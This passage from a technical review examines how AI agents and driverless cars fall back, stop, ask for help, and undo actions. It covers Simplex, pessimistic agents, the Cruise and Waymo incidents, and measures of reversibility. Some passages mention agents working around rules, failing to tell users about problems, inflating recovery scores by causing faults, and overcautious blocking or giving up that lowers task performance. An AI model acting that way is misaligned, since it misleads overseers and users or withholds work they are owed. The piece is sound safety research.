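$$\underbrace{10 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2}_{\text{until the next check}} + \underbrace{\frac{11^2}{2 \times 5}}_{\text{braking}} = 5.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 \text{ metres}.$$

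The simple controller must take over once the wall is closer than 17.35 metres, although the car could still stop within 10 metres. The same rule applies whether the complex controller is driving towards the wall because of a software bug, because it mistook the wall for fog, or for any other reason.

Now suppose the road is wet, and the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. A car that passes one check at the limit and accelerates until the next will hit the wall at about 5 metres per second. Simplex protects a system when novelty confuses the complex controller, but not when it makes the recovery region wrong.

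For the coding agent, the complex controller is the language model, and the simple one could be a short program that restores files from a snapshot. The recovery region contains every state in which this program can undo whatever the agent has done. Overwriting a file keeps the agent within the region if the snapshot is intact and the agent can't alter it. Sending an e-mail takes the agent outside the region, because restoring a snapshot can't unsend it. The switch therefore has to check e-mails before the agent sends them, while it can check most file changes afterwards.

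### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose that acting causes a loss of 1,000 with probability $p$ and that stopping costs 5, including the value of the delayed work. The expected loss from acting is $1000p$, so the agent should stop when

$$p > \frac{5}{1000} = 0.005.$$

An agent that is 99% sure an action is safe should therefore still stop.

Stopping can also do harm, for example if a car is on a railway crossing. If stopping causes a loss of $H$ with probability $q$, the agent should stop only when $1000p > 5 + qH$. With $H = 1000$, the threshold rises quickly:

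| Chance that stopping does harm | Stop if the risk of acting exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 10.5% |

Real triggers are imperfect. Suppose one step in 1,000 would cause a loss, and the trigger fires on 90% of these steps but also on 2% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 steps, it fires correctly 90 times and wrongly 1,998 times. If each stop loses 5 units of value and each harmful step would lose 1,000, the stops lose 10,440 units in total and prevent losses of 90,000, so the trigger is well worth using. But about 96% of its alarms are false, which adds to the risk that people approve requests without reading them.

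A bigger difficulty is that the agent has to estimate $p$, and its estimates are least reliable under novelty. In tests by Singh and colleagues, even GPT-5.5 failed to notice that anything was wrong in about 19% of runs, so it would not have known to ask for help in those runs.

### Pessimism and deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to make an agent avoid failures that nobody has described to it. Their idealised agent considers many world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it observes more. Then it takes the most probable models, one after another, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. Among these models $\mathcal{M}^\beta$, it prepares for the worst:

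$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

It finds the lowest value that any of the models predicts for each policy, then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

For the locked directory, the agent might have two main hypotheses, with the remaining 2% spread over others:

| World-model | Probability | Value of unlocking | Value of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
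| Somebody locked the directory by accident | 90% | 1 | 0.4 |
| The lock protects a backup | 8% | 0 | 0.4 |

An agent that maximises the average would unlock the directory. So would a pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.85$, because the accident model's weight alone exceeds that level. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent must also include the backup model. The worst case for unlocking is then 0, so the agent reports the problem.

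A pessimistic agent seldom tries anything new and would learn little by itself. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, that can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, favoring more probable models. It uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do, and hands over if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also hands over if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

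Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands over falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that hasn't happened before. The probability that it ever does so is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w},$$

where $w$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The factor $c_E$ concerns a second model, which matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. It is the probability of this second model divided by that of the true one.

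The proof depends on this second model. Until the event happens, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative probabilities. If the agent is pessimistic enough to include the second model, it expects no benefit from any plan that causes the event, even though nobody has told it that the event is bad.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.1, limiting the probability to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could make the decisions for a long initial period, which would raise $w$. They also mention earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

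The theorem applies only to events that have never happened before. Once the mentor has unlocked a directory, the theorem no longer covers unlocking directories in general. It still covers narrower events, such as unlocking a directory that holds a backup, but the agent has to be more pessimistic, because it will usually give a lower initial probability to a model that singles out such a specific event. The agent is also as reluctant to cause a good event for the first time as a bad one.

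All these results assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models. If it isn't, the agent may become confident in wrong models and drop the one that would have predicted the danger. A very large set of models makes this less likely, but then no computer can do the calculations. The results about performance and handing over also don't specify how long they will take to hold. Cohen and Hutter explain that no bound on an agent's total shortfall can cover all environments, because some contain traps it can't escape.

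The agent can be cautious without copying the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The pessimistic agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

The mentor also acts in the agent's place instead of approving or rejecting its plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even one so complicated that they would never stumble into it themselves. This is a weakness of schemes like Nayebi's, in which a person approves each proposed action.

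### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the world-models with a measure of similarity. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent sees a situation $x$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its payoff $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that step. The agent aims to maximise the product of its payoffs over all steps, because small risks add up, as they do for a dike over many years.

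Their main assumption, local generalisation, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do in situation $x$, and $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the distance between the two situations. If $L$ is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, following the advice for $x'$ adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk.

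Even with this assumption, the problem has no general solution. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. For example, suppose the possible situations are divided into 10,000 sections, and one of two actions is right in each section, with no pattern from one section to the next. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has no answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about 450,000 times. With $L = 1$, each wrong guess has an average chance of 0.0025% of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding one across all its wrong guesses is about 1 in 77,000.

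The outlook is better if the mentor follows a rule simple enough for an agent to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are repairable. The agent then works as follows:

1. It keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and picks one at random according to the weights.
2. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answer.
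3. Before it takes an action, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks.

Learning from a mentor's answers makes an agent's wrong actions rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the risk from each wrong action. Plaut and colleagues prove that, over time, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls toward zero.

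This can take a very long time. If $n$ numbers describe a situation and the agent runs for $T$ steps, the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps would require about 100,000 questions if one number describes the situation, and about 720,000 if ten are needed. Describing a coding agent's situation would probably take far more than ten numbers.

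Without a mentor, the agent can't know whether an untried action will lead to a very good outcome or a disaster. With a careless mentor, it only learns to be equally careless, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use an agent at all. Without local generalisation, the agent would have to avoid practically every mistake, which they prove is impossible even when the rule to be learned is simple.

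Local generalisation can fail on locked directories. A directory that somebody locked by accident can look almost identical to one locked to protect a backup, but the right actions are opposite. An agent that measures similarity by file names and error messages would apply the answer for one to the other. It needs a measure that clearly separates them, for example by including who set the lock and why. Choosing such a measure requires knowing in advance which details matter, and in a novel situation a detail that never mattered before can become important.

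The 2024 paper considers only whether the agent avoids catastrophes, so an agent that never does anything useful could still succeed. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to agents that also have to earn reward, with no resets and no prior knowledge. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor falls to zero, and it gradually stops needing help.

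They also criticise a common measure of success, by which an agent succeeds if it does as well as possible from its current situation. An agent that has ruined everything passes this test, because nothing it does can change the outcome.

### The Cruise collision

A driverless car often has no time to ask a mentor, so its engineers plan for a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that the car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The least risky state depends on the circumstances. A car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance or cause a rear-end collision, but to pull over, it has to keep moving.

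Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a fallback that went wrong in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard and steered right but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the accident as a side collision and made the car pull over. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres), according to Fortune (2024). She survived with severe injuries.

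Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the car failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

The trigger worked, since the car detected a collision and stopped. Pulling over is also sensible after a scrape with another car. The switch failed because wrong information led it to select pulling over when staying stopped would have been better.

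The earlier calculation suggests a different rule. Suppose staying put does 5 units of harm by blocking traffic, while moving does 1,000 if somebody is under the car. The car should then move only if it estimates a probability above 99.5% that nobody is there. A car that has just been in a collision and can't locate a nearby pedestrian has no basis for such a high estimate. Cruise developed a software update that, it reported, would have kept the car where it was.

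Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. This is rare for one car but less so for a fleet. The recall covered 950 copies of the software, and 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover 10 million miles in about 105 days and 100 million in just under three years.

The company's response was also incomplete at first. Fortune reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, not that it had dragged her. A law firm's review, which Cruise published, found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators when it briefed them the day after the collision. On 26 October, more than three weeks after the collision, Cruise paused its driverless fleet as a company-wide fallback.

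### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless cars can request help from a person, but too many did so at about the same time during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The power cut hit nearly a third of the city and switched off traffic lights across it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests piled up and the slow replies added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

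Here the trigger and the switch worked as Waymo had designed them to, and waiting a few seconds at a dark junction is reasonable. The return to normal driving failed because cars that had asked for confirmation couldn't continue without an answer, and the answers came too slowly. The longer the cars stayed stopped, the less safe they made the road for everyone else.

Waymo doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but an invented example shows how quickly such a system can jam. Suppose 500 agents together normally send 50 requests an hour, and the staff can answer 100 an hour. A shared shock raises the rate to 2,000. If the agents do other work while they wait, 1,900 unanswered requests pile up every hour. A request sent at the end of the first hour waits 19 hours. If the shock lasts two hours, the staff need another 76 hours to clear the backlog, because they can answer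 only 50 more requests an hour than normally arrive.

If every agent stops until it gets an answer, as a car at a junction does, the queue can never exceed 500. During the shock, each working agent sends four requests an hour. If $B$ agents are waiting after $t$ hours, and none were waiting at the start, then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = 4(500 - B) - 100, \qquad \text{so} \qquad B(t) = 475\,\big(1 - e^{-4t}\big).$$

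After 15 minutes, 300 agents are waiting. The number levels off at 475, which leaves only 25 at work, and each new request takes almost five hours. After the shock ends, the staff need nearly seven more hours to clear the queue. Doubling the staff wouldn't help much, since 450 agents would still be waiting.

Grouping the requests works better, because one person can answer all 2,000 together if they have the same cause. Waymo's main change is similar. It now gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The disadvantage is that one wrong answer reaches every car.

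The agents could also become less ready to ask for help as the queue grows. Suppose the loss of 5 in the earlier calculation was for a one-hour wait. A 4.75-hour wait would then mean a loss of 23.75, and the agent should stop only if the risk of acting exceeds about 2.4%, instead of 0.5%. To do this, the agent has to know how long the queue is, and it needs a safe behaviour that doesn't depend on an answer, such as leaving the junction and parking. Waymo eventually ordered this for its whole fleet when it paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

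Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stopped robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. This is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The theorems about asking for help are similarly limited, because they assume a single agent whose mentor always answers immediately. Even if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls towards zero over its lifetime, a shock that is new to every agent can make them all ask at about the same time.

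### Failing a task instead of breaking a rule

A language-model agent that meets an obstacle may keep looking for a way around it, as the accidental meltdowns showed. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code for its future models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), for public consultation. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, to accept shutdown, and to put human control above finishing a task.

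Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models has 37 pages and should guide their development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Microsoft published the draft before using it in training, so there is no evidence yet of how well models follow it.

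The rule would forbid the coding agent from unlocking a directory that an administrator has locked, even if the task then fails. The rule defines the safe behaviour but not when to trigger it. The agent still has to recognise that the lock is a deliberate restriction and not a fault like a full disk. If it can't tell, it has to ask, and it may then have to wait in a queue for an answer.

Developers also have to make sure that, in training, honestly reporting failure earns more than using a workaround. Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task and 0 for honestly reporting that it couldn't, and that reviewers catch half of all workarounds. If a workaround still earns the 1, the penalty for being caught has to exceed 2 before reporting is the better choice. If an honest report earns 0.5, the penalty only has to exceed 1. But the agent then also does better by reporting failure on any permitted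 task where its chance of success is below 50%, so it will give up on difficult work it could sometimes have finished. Developers could reduce this problem by giving the 0.5 only when a reviewer confirms that a rule prevented the agent from finishing, but this again takes up people's time.

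## Measures of recovery and reversibility

To know whether a fallback works, a developer has to measure what happens after the agent stops or fails. The usual measures are how far performance drops and how long it takes to return, and which of two failures is worse often depends on the measure used. The effects of an agent's actions need a separate measure, because the agent may be working normally again within minutes while a file it deleted is still missing.

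### Depth, duration and area

Let $Q(t)$ be a system's performance at time $t$, with 100 as the normal level. A disturbance begins at $t_0$, and performance is back to normal at $t_1$. The depth of loss is 100 minus the lowest value of $Q$, and the time to recover is $t_1 - t_0$. The area of lost performance combines them:

$$A = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \big[100 - Q(t)\big]\,dt$$

Earthquake engineers call this area the resilience triangle because performance that drops suddenly and recovers at a steady rate traces a triangle on a graph. The measure comes from a 2003 paper by Michel Bruneau and colleagues on how communities recover from earthquakes.

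Suppose the server that runs the coding agent's tests can fail in three ways. In a partial outage, its capacity drops to 60 and recovers steadily over 10 hours. In a slowdown, capacity stays at 90 for 40 hours. In a blackout, it drops to 0 and recovers steadily over 2 hours.

| | Partial outage | Slowdown | Blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Time to recover | 10 hours | 40 hours | 2 hours |
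| Area of lost performance | 200 | 400 | 100 |
| Area of squared loss | 5,333 | 4,000 | 6,667 |
| Time below a level of 85 | 6.25 hours | 0 | 1.7 hours |

The blackout is the worst of the three by depth but the mildest by time and area. If we square the loss before adding it up, as in the capacity example, the blackout becomes the worst again. The ranking depends just as much on the definition of "recovered". If users accept a level of 85, the slowdown never counts as a failure.

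Area is a good measure when the server can catch up later, because it equals the backlog. An area of 400 is four hours of the server's full output, whether the server lost it quickly or slowly. Depth matters more when a large enough drop makes something else fail. For example, if the program that monitors the agent runs on the same server, the blackout leaves the agent unsupervised but the slowdown doesn't.

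### How far a system can fall and still return

All three failures end in recovery, so their curves don't show how close the server came to never recovering. The size of the basin of attraction shows this, but only for a system that follows its usual rule. People can often rescue a system from outside its basin if they act in time and can afford it.

Viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a controlled system within limits, takes this into account. Let $K$ be a safe region. The states from which someone can return the system to $K$ within a time $T$ and at a cost of at most $C$ form the set

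$$\text{Rec}(T, C) = \{\, s : \text{some policy leads from } s \text{ to } K \text{ within } T \text{ and at a cost} \le C \,\}.$$

The lake model with $b = 0.42$ and no inflow, where the threshold is about 0.54, illustrates the difference. Suppose managers can remove 0.1 units per step. With two removals, they can rescue a lake that starts as high as 0.69, and with five, one that starts at 0.83. The lake's basin of attraction without intervention is the same in both cases, but the set of recoverable states grows with the number of removals.

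Whether the coding agent's actions are recoverable also depends on how much time is available and who may make the repair. If a backup takes six hours to restore, a deleted file can be recovered within a day but not within an hour. If only an administrator can restore the file, the agent cannot repair the loss alone. A claim that an action is recoverable should therefore specify the time allowed, the cost and who can carry out the recovery.

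### Recovery scores for AI agents

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) applied measures of this type to an agent that prevents overloads in a simulated power grid. The agent reads measurements from the grid every five minutes and can reroute power. The researchers falsified the measurements but did not alter the grid. They used random errors, small distortions calculated to make the agent's best action look worse, and a second agent that had learned to mislead the first. They averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks.

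They measured how long the reward fell after a disturbance, how long it then took to rise again, and the area between the reward curves with and without the disturbance. In one episode, the reward fell for about 190 steps (16 hours) and recovered over the next 110 (9 hours). The averages were as follows:

| | Random errors (five rates) | Calculated distortions | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
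| Total reward and survival time, compared with normal | Mostly above 90% | Above 90% | Below 30% |
| Declines per 1,000 steps | 0.64–0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Length of a decline, in steps | 431–480 | 476 | 424 |
| Length of a recovery, in steps | 393–527 | 467 | 518 |
| Area per 1,000 steps | 47–146 | 10 | 109 |

The trained attacker did by far the most damage, yet it caused the fewest and shortest declines, probably because the grid usually collapsed early and an episode that ends in a collapse can't include a long recovery. Time to recover can be measured only for systems that recover, so developers need to report it together with the share of systems that never recovered. The area also rose and fell irregularly as random errors became more frequent, which suggests that 35 episodes were too few for a stable estimate.

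Tjhay and colleagues found the problem with a different measure, which compared the state of the disturbed grid with that of an undisturbed one. By this measure, recovery took 1,057 steps on average under the trained attacker and between 288 and 452 under the other disturbances.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, the August 2026 study of simulated household tasks, measured what recovery costs. Its researchers added up an agent's extra planning, extra movement and lost progress from the moment it left its normal course until it was back, then divided the sum by the work that had remained. In successful runs, disturbances raised the average cost from 11.6 to 36.3. They also looked for the highest level of stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which an agent system still met minimum requirements. This stress capacity resembles the width of a basin. Four of the ten systems show how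 little one score reveals about another:

| System | Success rate | Recovery cost | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.50 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.66 |

ReAct has the lowest cost of all ten systems and one of the lowest success rates. An agent that gives up on difficult cases avoids the cost of recovering from them, so a low recovery cost is a good sign only if the success rate is also high.

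Improving one score could worsen another. When the researchers gave an agent hints after failed actions, its recovery cost fell from 59.1 to 33.7, but its completion score under stress also fell, from 0.887 to 0.819. When they instead made it break out of long waits, completion rose from 0.833 to 0.917, but recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6.

Rabanser and colleagues cover more aspects of reliability, with twelve metrics in four groups:

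- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order and consume similar resources.
- Robustness: how much success remains after tool faults, changes in data formats and rewordings of the instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both.
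- Safety: how often the agent violates a constraint, and how severe the violations are.

One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The study also tried five rewordings of each instruction and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only a little. Most models handled the injected faults well, but many had trouble with reworded instructions.

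None of the twelve metrics measures how long an agent takes to recover or whether anyone can repair the damage. The consistency metric also gives high scores to agents that fail consistently. For a task that an agent solves in a share $\hat p$ of its runs, outcome consistency is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, so an agent that solves it four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails every time scores 1.

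### What it means to undo an action

An agent can undo some actions completely, restoring the exact earlier state. It can only compensate for others, for example by sending a correction or paying a cancellation fee, and some it can't remedy at all. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) traces this classification to database research from the 1980s and argues that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility", because better planning can't undo an action such as sending an e-mail.

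Suppose an agent is ten steps into planning an event when the user changes the date, and it sent the invitations at step seven. The agent can keep its first six steps, send corrections and redo the rest. Zhai and colleagues tested this approach with simulated tools in 1,008 runs. The results were about as good as when the agent started over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. To make recovery easier still, developers have to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel.

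*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) sets out three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The study sorts 536 tools from 20 servers into five classes. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

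| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| Irreversible | Impossible | Never act without authorisation | 115 |

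Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are classed as irreversible. Changes to access rights count as hard to recover from, so the coding agent would have to ask before unlocking a directory, even though relative reachability would hardly penalise that action.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with the help of AI. When one of them reviewed a sample, also with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. They therefore don't claim that the labels are accurate or that using them reduces harm. The classes describe tools, so the 57% isn't the share of agents' actions that are irreversible.

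The experiments on recovery are more conclusive, though small. In one, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and somebody undid the agent's edit by restoring the whole file to its earlier version. This erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A procedure that merged the two sets of changes removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. Similarly, deleting a table the agent had created made a database look exactly as it had before, but also deleted a row somebody else had added to it.

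Similarity to an earlier state is a poor measure of recovery when other people share the environment, because restoring that state also undoes their later work. An agent that measures its impact against its starting state interferes with others in the same way. A better test checks separately whether the agent's mistake is gone and whether everyone else's later work is still there.

Recovery can also depend on details that aren't apparent from a tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. The versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested restored plain text fields, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored formatted text.

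### Knowing which actions are irreversible

An agent can ask before taking an irreversible action only if it recognises that the action is irreversible. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool's provider mark the tool as read-only or destructive, but not as compensable, meaning that a later action can offset its effects. When Waghmare and Sufi used these marks to classify 481 tools, the results differed from their list for 118 of them. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools and found that the marks were common but too coarse to fully express any of the information an agent needs to recover reliably from failed calls.

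*Small agents should know what their tools do* reports training small models to ask for confirmation before destructive actions. It counts sending an e-mail as destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. Models that never saw labels for the tools' effects tied the habit of asking to particular tool names, and lost much of it when the tools were new.

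A program outside the agent can also block actions that can't be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a sequence of steps to undo each proposed action. The program scores the sequence by its least reversible step, so a single irreversible step gives a score of 0, and it blocks actions that score below 0.8. The researchers tested it with six models in three customer-service settings, and average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. One small model improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, while a stronger one fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. The researchers note that reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so the blocked actions may have been worth blocking. But the lower rewards show that blocking every action an agent can't undo can make it worse at its tasks.

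### Checkpoints and compensating transactions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's files and memory. As with the snapshot in the Simplex example, restoring it can't undo anything outside them. If the coding agent pays for a server and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, the payment stands. The agent has also lost its memory of paying, so it may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that prevents such repeats by recording irreversible effects separately from the checkpoint.

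Engineers handle outside effects with compensating transactions, dividing a long task into steps and preparing an action to offset each one. Kang and colleagues describe two such agent systems. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it sets up a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS saves a checkpoint for each group of repairs, and a separate undo agent reverses the group if the repairs made things worse, as measured by a severity score.

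Compensation is limited by the least reversible step. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the trip over budget. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight, so the user loses €900 even though each tool worked correctly. Checking both prices first, or putting both bookings on hold, would have avoided the loss.

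People may also react to an action before the agent compensates for it. If an agent sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it, the supplier may already have ordered materials. Trofimov and Novikov call this a phantom compensation, because withdrawing the offer does not undo its consequences. The only protection is to control when outsiders can see an action.

Research on agents with long-term memory has paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on such agents and finds that only 27 offer any form of it, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include works that restore an agent's memory, compensate for a half-finished task, or reverse effects such as payments. Ding and colleagues expect the last group to be much smaller than 27. The survey covers a selection of research, so it doesn't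 show how many commercial products offer an undo function.

### When a retry acts twice

An agent may also do damage by trying to recover. Suppose it asks a billing service to charge a customer and gets no answer. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have charged the customer but its confirmation was lost. The customer may never be charged if the agent gives up, and may be charged twice if it tries again.

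*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often nine models duplicated an action in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, e-mail, databases and similar tasks. When the agents could look up what had happened, the strongest models almost always did so before retrying, and duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, they looked, found nothing and tried again, causing duplicates in 56% of runs. When the network itself delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%.

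An agent can't solve the problem of late requests by checking more carefully. Suppose it waits an hour, finds no charge and sends a new request. If the first request arrives after 61 minutes, the customer pays twice. A longer wait doesn't remove this risk unless the service guarantees a maximum delay. An agent that never retries avoids duplicates but fails whenever the first request was lost. Li proves that no strategy based on checking alone can avoid both errors.

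The service can prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The service carries out requests with the same key only once. When Li let every service accept such keys, the agents used them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the retry.

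Refunds can go wrong for the same reason. If the agent isn't sure whether a charge went through and refunds it to be safe, it may give the customer money they never paid. Trofimov and Novikov recommend refund tools that first check whether the charge happened.

### How often agents act irreversibly

The share of irreversible tools in a list doesn't show how often agents use them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) comes closer by reporting downloads of about 177,000 MCP tools. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the share of downloads for tools that change their surroundings, rather than only observe them, rose from 27% to 65%. Agents therefore have many more opportunities to do lasting damage. But this share counts a tool that edits a private draft the same as one that pays invoices, and downloads don't measure how often anyone uses a tool.

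A real rate would require records from the companies that run agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that these companies count the tasks their agents attempt, decline and abandon, and the tasks someone has to correct or reverse. They would also need to count irreversible actions, because a task that nobody reversed may have succeeded or may have been impossible to reverse.

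### Scores that reward the wrong agent

Once developers choose or train agents by a score, the score can improve while the agents get worse. Measures of recovery are especially prone to this because an agent can cause faults and then repair them. Suppose a server fails once a month for 10 hours. If an agent causes nine more faults that month and repairs each in six minutes, the average time to recover falls from 10 hours to 1.1 hours, but monthly downtime rises from 10 hours to 10.9.

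The share of errors that an agent repairs can also favor an agent that leaves more errors unrepaired. An agent that makes errors in 4 of 100 tasks and repairs 2 of them scores 50%. One that makes errors in 40 tasks and repairs 36 scores 90%, but leaves twice as many unrepaired. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found that extra credit for fixes during training more than doubled the share of commands that failed. Testers can avoid this problem by injecting the faults themselves and by counting any fault the agent causes as a loss, even if the agent repairs it.

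An undo function can make an agent less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tests in which a tool's results left out information the agent needed before acting. In one version of the test, 4 of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible than when it was irreversible. Acting more readily is reasonable if somebody can correct the mistake. But in another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

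Undoing an action can also hide a disclosure. Suppose the coding agent publishes a confidential file, notices the error and deletes the file ten minutes later. A comparison of the state before and after shows a complete recovery, even though strangers may have copied the file. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi don't let an operator use the existence of a backup to move a disclosure into a milder class. Li similarly grades agents against a permanent record in which a duplicate charge still counts after a refund. Developers could keep such a record, which the agent can't edit, and include the actions it has undone in their reports.

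Users' confidence isn't a substitute for such records. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built an interface that marks each of an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. In a study with 37 people, the interface increased participants' trust and their sense that they could recover from mistakes. The researchers replayed the same results in both conditions, so these increases didn't come from better performance by the agent.

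Averages can hide rare disasters even in a score designed to measure safety. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score as

$$1 - \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and the most serious has a severity of 1. Suppose one agent commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks, and another deletes a production database in 1% of them. Both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating any decline in this score as a breach of a hard limit, but the score itself still treats one deleted database like four small slips. Developers should therefore also report the worst outcome and the number of irreversible losses.

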